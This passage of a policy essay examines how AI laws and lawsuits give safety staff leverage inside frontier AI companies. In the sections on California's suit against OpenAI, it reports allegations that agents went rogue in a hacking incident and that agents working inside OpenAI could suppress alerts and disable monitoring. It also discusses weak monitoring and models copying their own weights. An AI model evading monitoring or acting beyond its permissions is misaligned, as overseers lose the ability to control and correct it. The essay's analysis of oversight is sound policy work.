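The state has not proved these allegations, and no court has ruled on them. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri's reply that the lawsuit appears to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards, and a new framework for recognising when agents depart from the company's instructions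 or goals. TRT Haber, citing the BBC, adds that OpenAI says it was transparent with the attorney general's office and responded to its requests. The two sides contradict each other about the subpoenas, and a judge can compare what the state requested with what it received.

### Why SB 53 is not in the title of the case

The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. IBTimes UK also describes two claims, neither under SB 53. SB 53 could still be relevant to the first claim, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices, which can include violations of other laws. But the state requests the Unfair Competition Law's penalty of $2,500 per violation, not SB 53's maximum of $1 million.

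There are several likely reasons for relying on general laws instead of SB 53, which the state wrote for companies like OpenAI. State officials had already concluded that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. SB 53 also sets no standard for how a company must secure or monitor a test environment, so a claim about that would have to rest on whatever OpenAI promised in its framework. Even a claim about misleading statements is easier under the older Unfair Competition Law, where the state generally has to show only that a statement was likely to deceive the public. SB 53 excuses statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

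If these were the reasons, SB 53 is hardest for the state to use when a company has promised little and no one has been hurt. A safety lead who relies on SB 53 alone would then underestimate her company's legal exposure. An internal policy that the company never designated as its SB 53 framework can still add to that exposure if executives have told the public that they follow it. She could tell the general counsel that the company advertises a safeguard that doesn't work, and that California is suing a competitor over much the same thing.

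The possible remedies differ too. SB 53 provides for penalties, but under the general laws a judge can order a company to change what it does. The lawsuit would force OpenAI to monitor its models and secure its test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. The state also wants the company to give up profits from the conduct it complains of. By comparison, the penalties could be trivial. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, they would come to $400,000. (California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people misled, which for a company with OpenAI's audience would produce a far larger sum.)

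Unlike any provision of SB 53, an order to monitor would give safety staff a duty they could cite and the company couldn't revise by publishing a new framework. Its wording would matter a great deal. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that METR has testified to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch their test models, or on instructions in prompts to restrain them. A bare order to "monitor" might let OpenAI continue this way. An order that specified who reads the alerts, and how quickly, would require the company to employ people for the job.

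### What a lawsuit means for the safety team

A company that invites outside investigators can choose what they examine. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research study the Hugging Face attack but limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, even though it had noticed irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, the researchers also agreed not to examine how effective the relevant safeguards had been, how far security had failed, or how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the researchers had done a good job but said their report left open what OpenAI knew and when.

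A court case can cover subjects the researchers had to leave out. If the lawsuit reaches discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, the state can seek internal messages and question employees under oath. The engineer who saw an odd alert in May could then describe it in her own words rather than through a lawyer's summary. Companies must also preserve relevant evidence once they expect a lawsuit, which makes it difficult to delete an old email asking for a better sandbox.

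This prospect gives managers at every frontier developer a reason to take written warnings seriously, but also a reason to discourage them. A company can, for example, have its lawyers commission a safety review and then claim that legal privilege protects the results. The review may be honest, but the safety team loses some influence if the findings go only to the legal department and not to the people who run the tests.

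The complaint makes this problem more acute because Bonta draws on OpenAI's own safety research. The Associated Press reports that he cites the company's disclosure in early October that agents working inside OpenAI could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites a company study published a month later that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. An executive who reads this may decide to act on the next worrying result before a prosecutor quotes it, or may decide that the company should publish less or stop funding this research.

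Staff may also approach the state themselves. Bonta's office has invited anyone with information relevant to the case to come forward, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Covered employees could already report dangers to Bonta, but a report made during a lawsuit is more likely to reach a lawyer who is looking for it.

### New York's office opens before its duties begin

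DIGIT, the New York office that will supervise companies under the RAISE Act, opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026, about seven weeks before the act takes effect.

The office won't learn much about a model's risks from registration alone, but whoever receives its inquiries will influence the answers. A safety lead could ask to be one of the company's three official contacts, or ask that the contacts pass every technical question to her team before replying. Either arrangement would take the company almost no effort, so it is sensible to request one in December.

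DIGIT's power to make further rules may matter more. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts of California's law would have given the attorney general a similar power to update its definitions, but the final version has the Department of Technology recommend changes to the Legislature. California would therefore have to pass another law to respond to an incident that its definitions miss. If New York's first incident reports contain too little detail to be useful, DIGIT may be able to require more by rule, depending on how far its powers extend.

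DIGIT can't collect the act's main penalties itself. The enforcement unit in the state attorney general's office has to sue the company for them. So a DIGIT official who finds a risk summary implausible may have to persuade lawyers in another agency to sue. Neither body has had a chance to show how this will work.

### An auditor every year in Illinois

Officials in California and New York mostly wait for a filing, a tip or an accident. From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have an audit every year, whether or not anything has gone wrong. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual third-party audits of leading companies' safety practices, according to Mission Local.

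On METR's reading, the Illinois auditor will check whether the company followed its framework and the statute, not whether its models are safe. If a framework forbids releasing a model above a high capability threshold until someone has verified its misuse monitor, the auditor would ask which models reached the threshold, when the company released them, and when someone verified the monitor. The safety team has those records. Even an auditor who knew nothing about AI could see that verifying the monitor three days after release was a breach.

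However, the company passes the audit if the dates are in order. The verification might have consisted of ten easy attacks that any monitor would catch, and a skilled attacker might get past the company's monitor in an afternoon. An audit of procedures would not reveal this unless the framework specified how hard the test had to be. A clean audit could even hurt the safety team, because an executive can cite it the next time someone complains that the monitor is weak.

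Even so, this kind of check can change what happens in the week before a launch. A manager who skips a required test can expect someone to ask for the result within about a year, even if nothing goes wrong and nobody complains. When the company drafts its framework, safety staff can prepare for such checks by proposing promises that leave a dated record, such as a written opinion from the head of evaluations before each release.

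### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also includes an outside auditor, along with internal controls and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to more outside checking than SB 53 requires, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a company could dismiss its auditor the day before a launch without breaking the law.

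The accord might still gain some force through state law. Bonta's case against OpenAI rests partly on the claim that the company advertised safeguards it did not have. A company that falsely told the public that an independent auditor checks its safety controls could face the same kind of claim in California. It might also violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A safety lead at one of the six companies could therefore look up what her employer has said publicly about the accord, since those statements may bind the company more than the accord does.

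### Too few people to read the answers

A regulator needs staff who can tell a good answer from a bad one. If an evaluator at the company spends a week on a careful reply to the regulator and no official asks a follow-up question, her manager will reasonably conclude that a day would have been enough.

California has been hiring technical staff. By late 2025 Bonta planned to recruit an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. In early 2026 he told Reuters that he was building an AI accountability programme, as reported in The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. The lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that the office can now handle a technical case, although a single large case could occupy much of a small team.

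Regulators also compete with the companies for staff. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) is a guide to implementing laws like SB 53, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. One of its writers, Michael Chen, now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports and risk summaries. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised the group, has joined OpenAI. Three people are too few to show a trend, but a state government will find it hard to match what those companies pay.

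The guide describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify the companies' claims. It concludes that California still needs to get better at evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. State agencies moved in that direction eight days later. Varona (2026) reports in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* that their recommendations for new legislation include safety and security standards and ongoing oversight of developers. These proposals will bind companies only if the Legislature adopts them.

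### Secrecy and the right not to speak

Confidentiality makes it harder for safety staff to compare their company with others. An evaluator who got six days to test a model would have a strong argument for more time if she knew that a competitor had reported 25 days to the AI Office. But the companies' model reports are confidential, and the Commission hasn't named the companies that received its safety questions. California's yearly reports will be anonymous too. Court cases are more open, so safety staff elsewhere may learn more about what a regulator considers inadequate from the OpenAI lawsuit than from all of these reports together.

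A separate lawsuit could reduce what companies have to publish. Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, is challenging AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. According to Sokhansanj's commentary for LawAI, the company argues that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets, in violation of the Fifth Amendment, and compels it to speak, in violation of the First. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their summaries and have not sued.

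Although the case concerns training data rather than safety, legal experts fear that an appeals court ruling could undermine disclosure laws across the country even if the company loses, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* predicted in July 2026 that the court would issue its opinion later that year. A broad ruling would probably threaten published frameworks and transparency reports more than confidential reports to officials, because a company could more easily argue that a requirement to publish compels it to speak. Safety staff would then lose the promises that outsiders can check, which are the easiest to use as leverage.

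### Could Washington cancel the state laws?

Congress could remove much of this by passing a federal law that displaces the states' rules, as the Trump administration wants. Federal agencies might also try to displace them. In 2025 the Federal Communications Commission suggested it might use its own authority to pre-empt state AI laws. Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025).

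The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in September 2026, Mission Local reported, and California's agencies still described a federal gap in November. The midterm elections have probably made a law on the administration's terms less likely. Uuk reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. However, some Democrats also prefer national rules. Representative Ro Khanna, who had opposed SB 1047, told Mission Local that federal regulation is the better approach. A strict federal law might help safety staff more than SB 53 does, but one that copied SB 53 and blocked states from going further would cancel the Illinois audit requirement before any audits had begun.

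The possibility of federal pre-emption can weaken the state laws even if it never happens. A company that has to prepare for an audit in 2028 must decide in 2027 whether to pay for better records. An executive who doesn't want to spend the money can argue that the federal government may abolish the audit first, and nobody can rule that out. This argument is weaker against duties that already apply. The Commission's powers don't depend on Congress, and a federal law aimed at state AI statutes might not affect the general laws behind California's lawsuit. A safety lead who needs better logs would therefore do well to justify the request by citing the questions the Commission has already sent.

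## How a legal duty changes a decision inside the company

A legal duty affects a launch only through the people who make the launch decision. Suppose a company earns $40 billion a year and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. Its new model reached the evaluators late, so they will have only ten working days with it before launch, half of what the Code recommends. The safety lead asks for a two-week delay, which the head of product says would cost $50 million.

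### From the safety lead to the chief executive

The safety lead goes first to the company's lawyer, who asks what rule the company would break by launching on time. Ten days of testing isn't automatically a breach, but she can point out that the cyber tests need five runs to give a reliable result and that ten days allow only two.

The lawyer can use this because the company must justify the remaining risk to the AI Office in its model report. She tells the head of product that the company can't yet support the statement it is about to make.

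He could have ignored a researcher who worries about hackers. Overruling the lawyer is riskier because he might have to explain it later, so he looks for a way to satisfy her without delaying the whole launch. He could pay for more computing power and run the tests in parallel, or start with a few hundred trusted customers. He could also launch on time in the United States and delay only in Europe. That would be bad for the safety lead, because her argument rests on European rules and American users would get a model that nobody had finished testing. If the company's Californian framework promises the same tests, the lawyer can rule out the early American launch.

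If they can't agree, the question goes to the chief executive. By then the technical argument may be only one sentence on a slide, next to a figure of $50 million. He will want to know how likely it is that anyone will enforce the rule, and what enforcement would cost the company.

### A simple test

A request gains leverage from a legal duty when:

**chance of enforcement × total cost of a breach > cost of granting the request**

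The total cost includes fines, lost access to a market, court orders, embarrassing disclosures in litigation and damage to the company's reputation. Each has its own probability, so in practice the left side is a sum.

In the example, the company's turnover, the cost of delay and all the probabilities are invented. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, so a 20% chance of it has an expected cost of $0.2 million. Even if the fine were certain, it would be only 2% of the $50 million cost of the delay. The EU maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover, or $1.2 billion for this company, and a 5% chance of that has an expected cost of $60 million. The expected fines total $60.2 million, which is more than the delay would cost, so a chief executive who did this calculation would grant the two weeks.

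But nearly all of the $60.2 million depends on a guessed probability and on the assumption that the Commission would impose the maximum fine. The table shows the expected EU fine if either changes.

| Chance of an EU fine | Maximum fine ($1.2 billion) | A quarter of the maximum ($300 million) | A twentieth of the maximum ($60 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $12 million | $3 million | $0.6 million |
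| 5% | $60 million | $15 million | $3 million |
| 20% | $240 million | $60 million | $12 million |

Only three of the nine results exceed the cost of the delay. For the expected fine to equal that cost, a maximum fine would have to be just over 4% likely, and nobody can reliably tell a 3% chance from a 5% chance when there are no reported fines to learn from. A fine of a twentieth of the maximum would have to be about 83% likely. The smaller fines are also more realistic, because the AI Act requires the Commission to consider the gravity and duration of a breach and to keep the fine proportionate. A maximum fine for giving evaluators 10 days instead of 20 would be surprising.

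The other costs help the safety lead's case, but they are even harder to estimate. If the Commission took the model off the European market for a month and that cost the company $200 million, a 2% chance of it would add $4 million to the expected cost. A court order, like the one California wants against OpenAI, could require the company to spend for years on monitoring it would otherwise have cut. In a lawsuit, the other side might obtain the email in which the evaluator said she completed two of five runs, and business customers who read about it might choose another supplier. No statute sets a maximum for these losses, so a chief executive who wants to launch can assume they are small.

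The test also overstates the case for the safety lead's request, because it counts the whole risk as removed if the company grants it. Suppose two more weeks of testing would cut the chance of the maximum fine from 5% to 2%. The delay would then reduce the expected fine by 3% of $1.2 billion, or $36 million, which is less than the delay costs. A more accurate test would multiply the cost of a breach by the *reduction* in the chance of enforcement.

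The cost of granting a request can also rise. OpenAI said that stronger security for testing and training its models had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Evaluations are getting more expensive too. Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to "mitigate the risks"* argues that finding out what a model can do now takes considerable time and computing power. As these costs rise, a fixed fine of $1 million is enough to justify fewer requests.

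However, a delay hurts a company less if its competitors have to wait as well. Fortune (2024) reported that Miles Brundage, a policy adviser who left OpenAI in 2024, wrote that companies cut corners partly because they find it hard to make credible commitments about safety and to verify them. He thought regulation could help bring private interests closer to society's. If every developer has to give its evaluators four weeks, the head of product can't claim that the company will lose all its customers to competitors in that time. A company may even welcome a rule for this reason. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the monitoring duty OpenAI wants could create a "moat" against smaller competitors. Whatever OpenAI's motive for proposing that duty, its safety staff could benefit from it.

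Few executives will calculate any of this. They are more likely to remember a competitor's lawsuit or a warning from their own lawyer and weigh it against a launch date they have already announced. The launch is also next week, while a fine might come in three years, when somebody else may be running the company.

### A ten-person team with 30 working days

A safety lead can't control how likely the Commission is to impose a fine, but she can lower the cost of her request by making it earlier. Suppose the same launch is still 30 working days away and the model is ready to test. If she asks for access today, the launch doesn't have to be delayed, and the request costs perhaps $2 million in computing power and engineers' time. If the maximum EU fine were the only penalty, a one-in-600 chance of it would now be enough to justify the request.

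Twenty days of access leave ten for fixes, which is tight. If the evaluators report on day 20 that users can easily get around a safeguard, the engineers have those ten days to strengthen it, and the evaluators need some of that time to test it again. If the model arrives five days late, the time for fixes shrinks to five days. The safety lead should therefore also ask for an early review of the results around day ten, while there is still time to fix any problems.

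The team has ten people, so it has 300 person-days before launch. If reports for regulators take 90 of them, that uses 30% of its time. Whether the team still gains from the law depends on how much access the company would have given it anyway.

With the law, the other seven have the model for 20 days, which gives them up to 140 person-days of testing. Suppose a careless company would otherwise have given all ten people the model for the last eight days. They would have had only 80 person-days, so the team is much better off with the law, even after the paperwork. A careful company might have given them 15 days without being told to. That would have been 150 person-days, so the law has cost the team ten. The break-even point is 14 days. (If the reports took half the team's time, it would be ten.)

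The arithmetic is crude, because testers don't all do equally useful work and some preparation doesn't need the finished model. It gives some support to the hopeful view that these duties help most where leaders care least about safety, but it assumes that a careless company would provide the 20 days, which it may try to avoid.

The 90 person-days are a guess, and there seems to be no good public figure for the burden. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* notes that the Code doesn't discuss the cost of compliance, except to say that work on systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources". The safety lead can reduce the burden by keeping one dated record of each test and letting the legal department turn it into whatever each regulator requires. She can also ask for a technical writer, since the reporting duty belongs to the company and one writer's salary is small compared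 with the cost of three researchers' time.

### Which requests the law supports

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises the Californian and European rules for people who work at AI companies. The ratings below are judgements based on those rules and apply to a large developer that has signed the Code.

| Request | Legal support | What the safety team can cite | How a manager might refuse |
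|---|---|---|---|
| A test or safeguard that the company's framework names | Strong | SB 53's duty to comply with the framework | Change the framework and explain the change publicly |
| Time, access and computing power to evaluate a new model | Strong in the EU, weak in California | The Code's standards for evaluation teams | Argue that a familiar test needs less |
| An outside evaluator for a much more capable model | Strong in the EU, weak in California | The Code's rules on independent evaluation | Argue that the model is no more dangerous than an older one |
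| Protecting model weights against criminals and insiders | Strong | The Code's minimum security goal, and security promises in the framework | Argue that current protection is adequate |
| Protecting model weights against a foreign intelligence service | Weak | The Code's reference to "other expected threat actors" | Say that the company doesn't expect such an attack |
| Logs and staff to detect incidents | Weak to moderate | Reporting duties in both places | Point out that there was nothing to report last year |
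| Monitoring AI agents that work inside the company | Weak | The framework's section on internal use | Say that the framework promises nothing this specific |
| Long-term alignment research | None | Nothing | Say no |

Weight security could matter more than its name suggests to people who fear misaligned AI. According to Kodama and Chen, the Code's minimum security goal covers insider threats, including a model that copies its own weights out of the company. A researcher who can't get funding to study scheming models may therefore get it for controls that would stop such a model from escaping. She should probably ask together with the security team, which can cite the same duty and usually has a larger budget.

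The Code gives the safety team a good argument for keeping incident logs, because a signatory can't use deleted logs to explain a serious incident. The team has a weaker argument for paying people to read the logs at night. That argument is stronger for models already on the market, because the Code also requires continuous monitoring after release (Center for AI Safety, *AI Safety Newsletter #59*).

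Long-term alignment research has no legal support because no report or launch depends on it. A researcher might study whether models far more capable than today's could hide their goals. If part of her work produces a better test for models that conceal dangerous abilities, she can present that part as evaluation, since the Code requires tests that minimise the risk of concealment. The rest of her work may suffer because of the law. When the team loses 90 person-days to reports, her manager has to cut other work, and her project is the one he can cut without asking the lawyer.

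### When lawyers take over

Lawyers can also take over the work that a duty creates. The best evidence comes from cybersecurity, where companies that suffer a breach now often put an outside lawyer in charge of the response. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed 69 people, including lawyers, investigators and insurers, between 2020 and 2022. They found that lawyers often restricted contact between the investigators and the company's staff, limited who could see the findings, and told investigators not to recommend improvements. One lawyer said that when he was offered nine ideas for fixing a client's systems, he answered "that's great but don't put those in the report". He feared that the client would adopt only three and then suffer another breach that one of the others would have prevented.

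About half of the 23 lawyers interviewed said they normally had investigators write no final report. One investigator estimated that lawyers wanted a report in fewer than 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups". Lawyers had become more cautious after court decisions in 2020 made them doubt they could keep such reports secret.

The study has limits, some of which Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge. Interviews can't establish how common a practice is, and the researchers didn't speak to companies' in-house general counsels, the lawyers a safety team would usually deal with. An AI company's evaluators are also harder to exclude than a hired investigator, because they work there.

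The interviews also suggest that a legal duty to write things down can overcome a lawyer's preference for silence. Some lawyers said they might ask for a full report if the client had demanding regulators to satisfy. One explained that European privacy law and American health privacy law often require a company to document its findings, so his firm prepares a separate report to meet that requirement. A lawyer may still keep the franker version to himself. The Code creates this kind of duty by requiring a model report and a root-cause analysis. California requires a "short and plain statement," which a company can much more easily produce without learning anything.

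A safety lead has the best chance of avoiding a takeover if she works with the company's lawyer before anything goes wrong. She could offer to write the technical parts of every filing, and ask in return to see the final version and receive all test results directly. This helps the lawyer, who can't judge whether a sentence about a sabotage test is true, because the company may be liable if it isn't. These terms are much harder to agree on during an incident, when the lawyer has 72 hours to file and no particular reason to trust the safety team.

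### Accounts from people who were there

No current or former employee of a frontier developer seems to have publicly described how citing SB 53 or the Code won or lost an argument inside the company. Brundage's remarks were about the whole industry and came before both SB 53 and the Code. Zico Kolter testified about delayed OpenAI models as the chair of a board committee, not as a member of staff. Any account of how such arguments usually go therefore rests mostly on inference.

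The closest detailed accounts come from Meta, which trains frontier models, but they concern children's safety in virtual reality. In *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), a former Meta researcher told the US Senate that company lawyers reviewed sensitive research at every stage. He wrote that they rejected entire studies because having the data would be "risky" for Meta, and that after a whistleblower's disclosures in 2021 they edited the results of nearly every report he published. In *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (2025), his former colleague wrote that legal review made research much slower. She was the only researcher in her group who specialised in young users, but the lawyers never let her study children under 13, so she looked for evidence of harm in public app reviews instead.

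Meta disputes this. In statements Savage quotes, the company said that lawyers only offer advice and never edit results, and that research leaders decide which studies to pursue. It also said it had approved almost 180 studies on safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. Sattizahn says that six researchers gave sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents. Savage and Sattizahn support each other on the main points, but both are in open conflict with the company.

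If the allegations against Meta are accurate, legal risk made safety research harder there. One reason may be that American children's privacy law puts duties on a company that *knows* it has users under 13. *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta*, from Senator Blackburn's office, summarises allegations that Meta's lawyers refused research, citing "regulatory concerns", and that the company was trying to avoid actual knowledge of children on its platform.

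SB 53 creates more of this incentive than the Code does, because it requires a company to summarise only the assessments of internal use that it chooses to make. The Code requires a company to assess a new model, so a company that doesn't know what the model can do has failed to comply.

### Privilege

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communication between a lawyer and a client for the purpose of legal advice. A company that wants to keep test results out of court can try to extend it to red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses. To do this, Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke recommend two separate sets of tests, preferably by different teams, in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*. One set covers ordinary business questions such as performance. The other looks for legal risks under an outside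 lawyer's direction, and its results go to as few employees as possible.

They think a claim of privilege is clearest when the tests are run mainly to comply with specific laws. That could be awkward for safety staff, because a law that requires dangerous-capability tests also gives the company a better excuse to put those tests under a lawyer's control. In the worst case, outside testers find a way around a bioweapons safeguard, and the people who built the safeguard never find out.

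Privilege has limits that work in the safety team's favour. It doesn't protect the underlying facts, so the other side in a lawsuit can still ask an employee under oath what the model was able to do. Routine testing in the ordinary course of business doesn't become privileged because a lawyer was copied into the emails. A company can also lose the protection by deliberately giving the results to a regulator, and Eichen and colleagues therefore advise disclosing as little as possible. A signatory of the Code can't follow that advice, because its model report must contain all results relevant to systemic risk. (Lawyers may argue that a compulsory report doesn't waive privilege. When Eichen and colleagues wrote, no court had ruled directly on privilege in AI red teaming.)

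The safety lead can propose that pre-release evaluations remain ordinary business records, available to everyone who has to fix the problems found, and that only the lawyer's advice about them be privileged. If the company insists on having a lawyer direct the tests, she should ask to receive the results. Even the strict version of the rule allows the company to share them with employees whose job is to address the risks, as hers is.

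### Writing a warning that someone can use

A company that fears lawsuits may also discourage its staff from writing warnings at all. This fear is reasonable, because red teaming produces many written records, and a plaintiff could use a message showing that the company knew about a flaw and did nothing as evidence.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues, drawing on nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity, that thorough documentation reduces liability for responsible developers. This is a good argument at a company that acts on its warnings, because the record then shows that it took care. It won't persuade an executive who intends to ignore a warning, since the record would then only be evidence against the company. The safety lead has the most leverage over him once her warning is in writing, which is why he would prefer her to raise it in conversation.

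A specific warning can be harder to suppress. Suppose an evaluator writes, "This launch is reckless and probably illegal." She can't support the legal claim, and the company's lawyer will first want to limit who sees it. She could instead write, "Our framework requires us to verify the misuse monitor before release. Nobody has tested it on this model. The test takes nine working days and needs two engineers." This version is less dramatic but probably more damaging to a company that ignores it. It also gives the lawyer something to act on, because the company can fix the problem within nine working days and have a record of doing so.

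She should put the facts in one message and send her legal questions to the lawyer in another, so the company can keep the legal discussion confidential without hiding the test results. She should also be careful about asking a chatbot to help her prepare. Cox (2026), in *Your AI Prompts Aren't Thinking*, warns in-house lawyers that privilege doesn't cover a document merely because someone meant to discuss it with a lawyer later. He cites a New York criminal case in which prosecutors argued that documents a defendant had generated with Claude were not privileged.

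### Overstating the legal risk

Safety staff can also lose leverage by overstating the legal risk. Suppose the safety lead had told the chief executive that launching after ten days of testing was illegal and would cost the company $1.2 billion. The lawyer would have had to correct her in front of him, because the 20 days are a recommendation and the Commission would be unlikely to impose the maximum fine. The chief executive would then have had a reason to doubt her next warning, which might concern a safeguard that the law does require.

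The simplest precaution is to let the lawyer describe the legal risk while the safety lead describes the technical one. If the safety lead has to do both, she should distinguish what the law requires from what it recommends, and give a range instead of the worst case. On the invented figures above, a 5% chance of an EU fine has an expected cost of between $3 million and $60 million. That range is wide, but an executive can check it with his own lawyer and get a similar answer. She should also read the clause she is citing, since Kodama and Chen warn that their summary doesn't replace the official text.

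She also needs to save the legal argument for requests that depend on it. Some safety work, such as a monitor that also catches fraud, makes commercial sense, and an executive may agree to it without hearing about fines. If she cites the law every time, he will learn to ask whether the law requires each thing she wants. She will then have no good answer when she asks him to fund long-term alignment research.

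## What compliance duties achieved in other regulated industries

Long before anyone regulated frontier AI, governments required companies to write plans, keep records and put someone in charge of a public goal. Researchers have studied how such duties worked in employment, privacy and pollution law, and a public inquiry examined one in British military aviation. This work looked at whether organisations behaved differently, and none of it measured whether safety staff won more arguments. It is still useful here because a duty that never changes what a company does can't have given its staff much leverage.

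### How a written policy comes to count as compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the theory of symbolic compliance from American civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without telling employers which policies or offices they needed to prevent it. According to *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015), employers responded with visible measures such as equal opportunity offices, grievance procedures and written policies. They often gave the offices no real authority, and everyday decisions went on much as before. Lawyers assured their clients that these structures would protect them from lawsuits, and made the same argument in court. Judges then began to treat an employer's policies as evidence that it had not discriminated, whether or not the policies worked. Edelman called this legal endogeneity, meaning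 that the organisations a law regulates come to define what counts as obeying it.

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested the last step on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions in discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly inferred fair treatment from the mere presence of a policy or procedure. Judges were most likely to do this when the employee had little clout and when the ruling concerned something nobody could observe directly, such as an employer's motives. The 2015 study used the same data and found that employers were much more likely to win when judges deferred in this way. Deference was associated with a larger drop in employees' chances of winning before liberal judges than before conservative ones, although liberal judges otherwise tended to favour employees.

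These studies can't show that deference decided the cases. A judge who already thought a claim was weak on other grounds might have cited the employer's policy to support that conclusion. Court opinions also reveal little about what happened inside the companies, so Krieger and colleagues rely on other research for that. They accept that one type of structure did work. Employers promoted more women and minorities when they had concrete goals and were accountable for meeting them.

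The finding about unobservable facts should worry AI safety staff. An official who can't see whether a model would help a terrorist may be tempted to settle for what he can see, such as its developer's safety committee and 40-page framework. The process Edelman described was also under way in AI before the American laws passed, since those laws largely copied what leading developers were already doing.

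### Paper trails in privacy law

In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), the legal scholar Ari Waldman argues that the same thing is happening to privacy law. He interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives of firms that sell compliance software, and watched demonstrations of their products. Some legal requirements, such as "privacy by design", were so unclear that the privacy professionals could largely decide what they meant, and they often thought more about the company's risk of a lawsuit or an investigation than about its customers' privacy. Clearer rules didn't solve the problem, because they mostly prescribed a process, and software could document that process without doing much to protect privacy.

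Waldman did not measure whether customers had more or less privacy after a law took effect, and Europe's General Data Protection Regulation and California's privacy act were both still new when he wrote. Daniel Solove, another privacy scholar, disagrees with part of Waldman's conclusion. Solove wrote in his introduction to an interview with Waldman on TeachPrivacy that many privacy laws and company programmes are generally good, despite significant shortcomings.

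A frontier developer can produce paperwork even more easily than the companies Waldman studied, because its own models can draft a plausible risk summary in minutes. That could save safety staff some time on reports, but it could also let the company file a report without consulting them.

### The Nimrod safety case

AI catastrophes would be rare, unlike discrimination and privacy violations, so military aviation is a closer comparison. On 2 September 2006, XV230, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. The Ministry of Defence had obtained a safety case for the aircraft in 2004–05. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

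Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led the official inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He traced the loss of Nimrod XV230 to several causes, including a dangerous design, an ageing aircraft and budget cuts, but he called the safety case the best opportunity to find the fatal risk. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he recalled how people wasted that opportunity. The ministry had outsourced the work to the aircraft's original manufacturers. Nobody who flew or maintained Nimrods at their base took part, and very few people there knew the safety case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed XV230, had no proper solution.

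The review's executive summary, part of which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people writing the safety case thought they already knew the aircraft was safe, so they collected documents that supported that conclusion, which they could do without being dishonest. An AI executive can similarly reason that because the last five models caused no catastrophe, the sixth is probably fine and the risk assessment is a formality before launch.

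Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Their writers gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked the process instead of the argument. Lord Cullen had heard a similar criticism of British railways during his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash, when a former railway inspector told him that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether a safety case was adequate. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, the Nimrod safety case also diverted resources from managing the aircraft's safety.

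An inquiry into one disaster can't show how many fires other safety cases prevented. It is also uncertain whether the ground crew would have saved XV230, because fuel leaks had gone on for so long that they no longer alarmed people. Haddon-Cave himself considers safety cases invaluable when organisations use them properly. He recommended keeping them but making them much shorter, writing them in-house, and giving front-line operators and maintainers a major role. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that the writers would start by looking for danger.

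At an AI company, the nearest equivalent of the ground crew is the team that tests and monitors the models. If the legal department or a consultancy writes the risk assessment without that team, the company repeats the ministry's mistake. A safety lead who wants to write the technical sections could reasonably send the general counsel an account of XV230 to support the request.

### Privacy officers who gained influence

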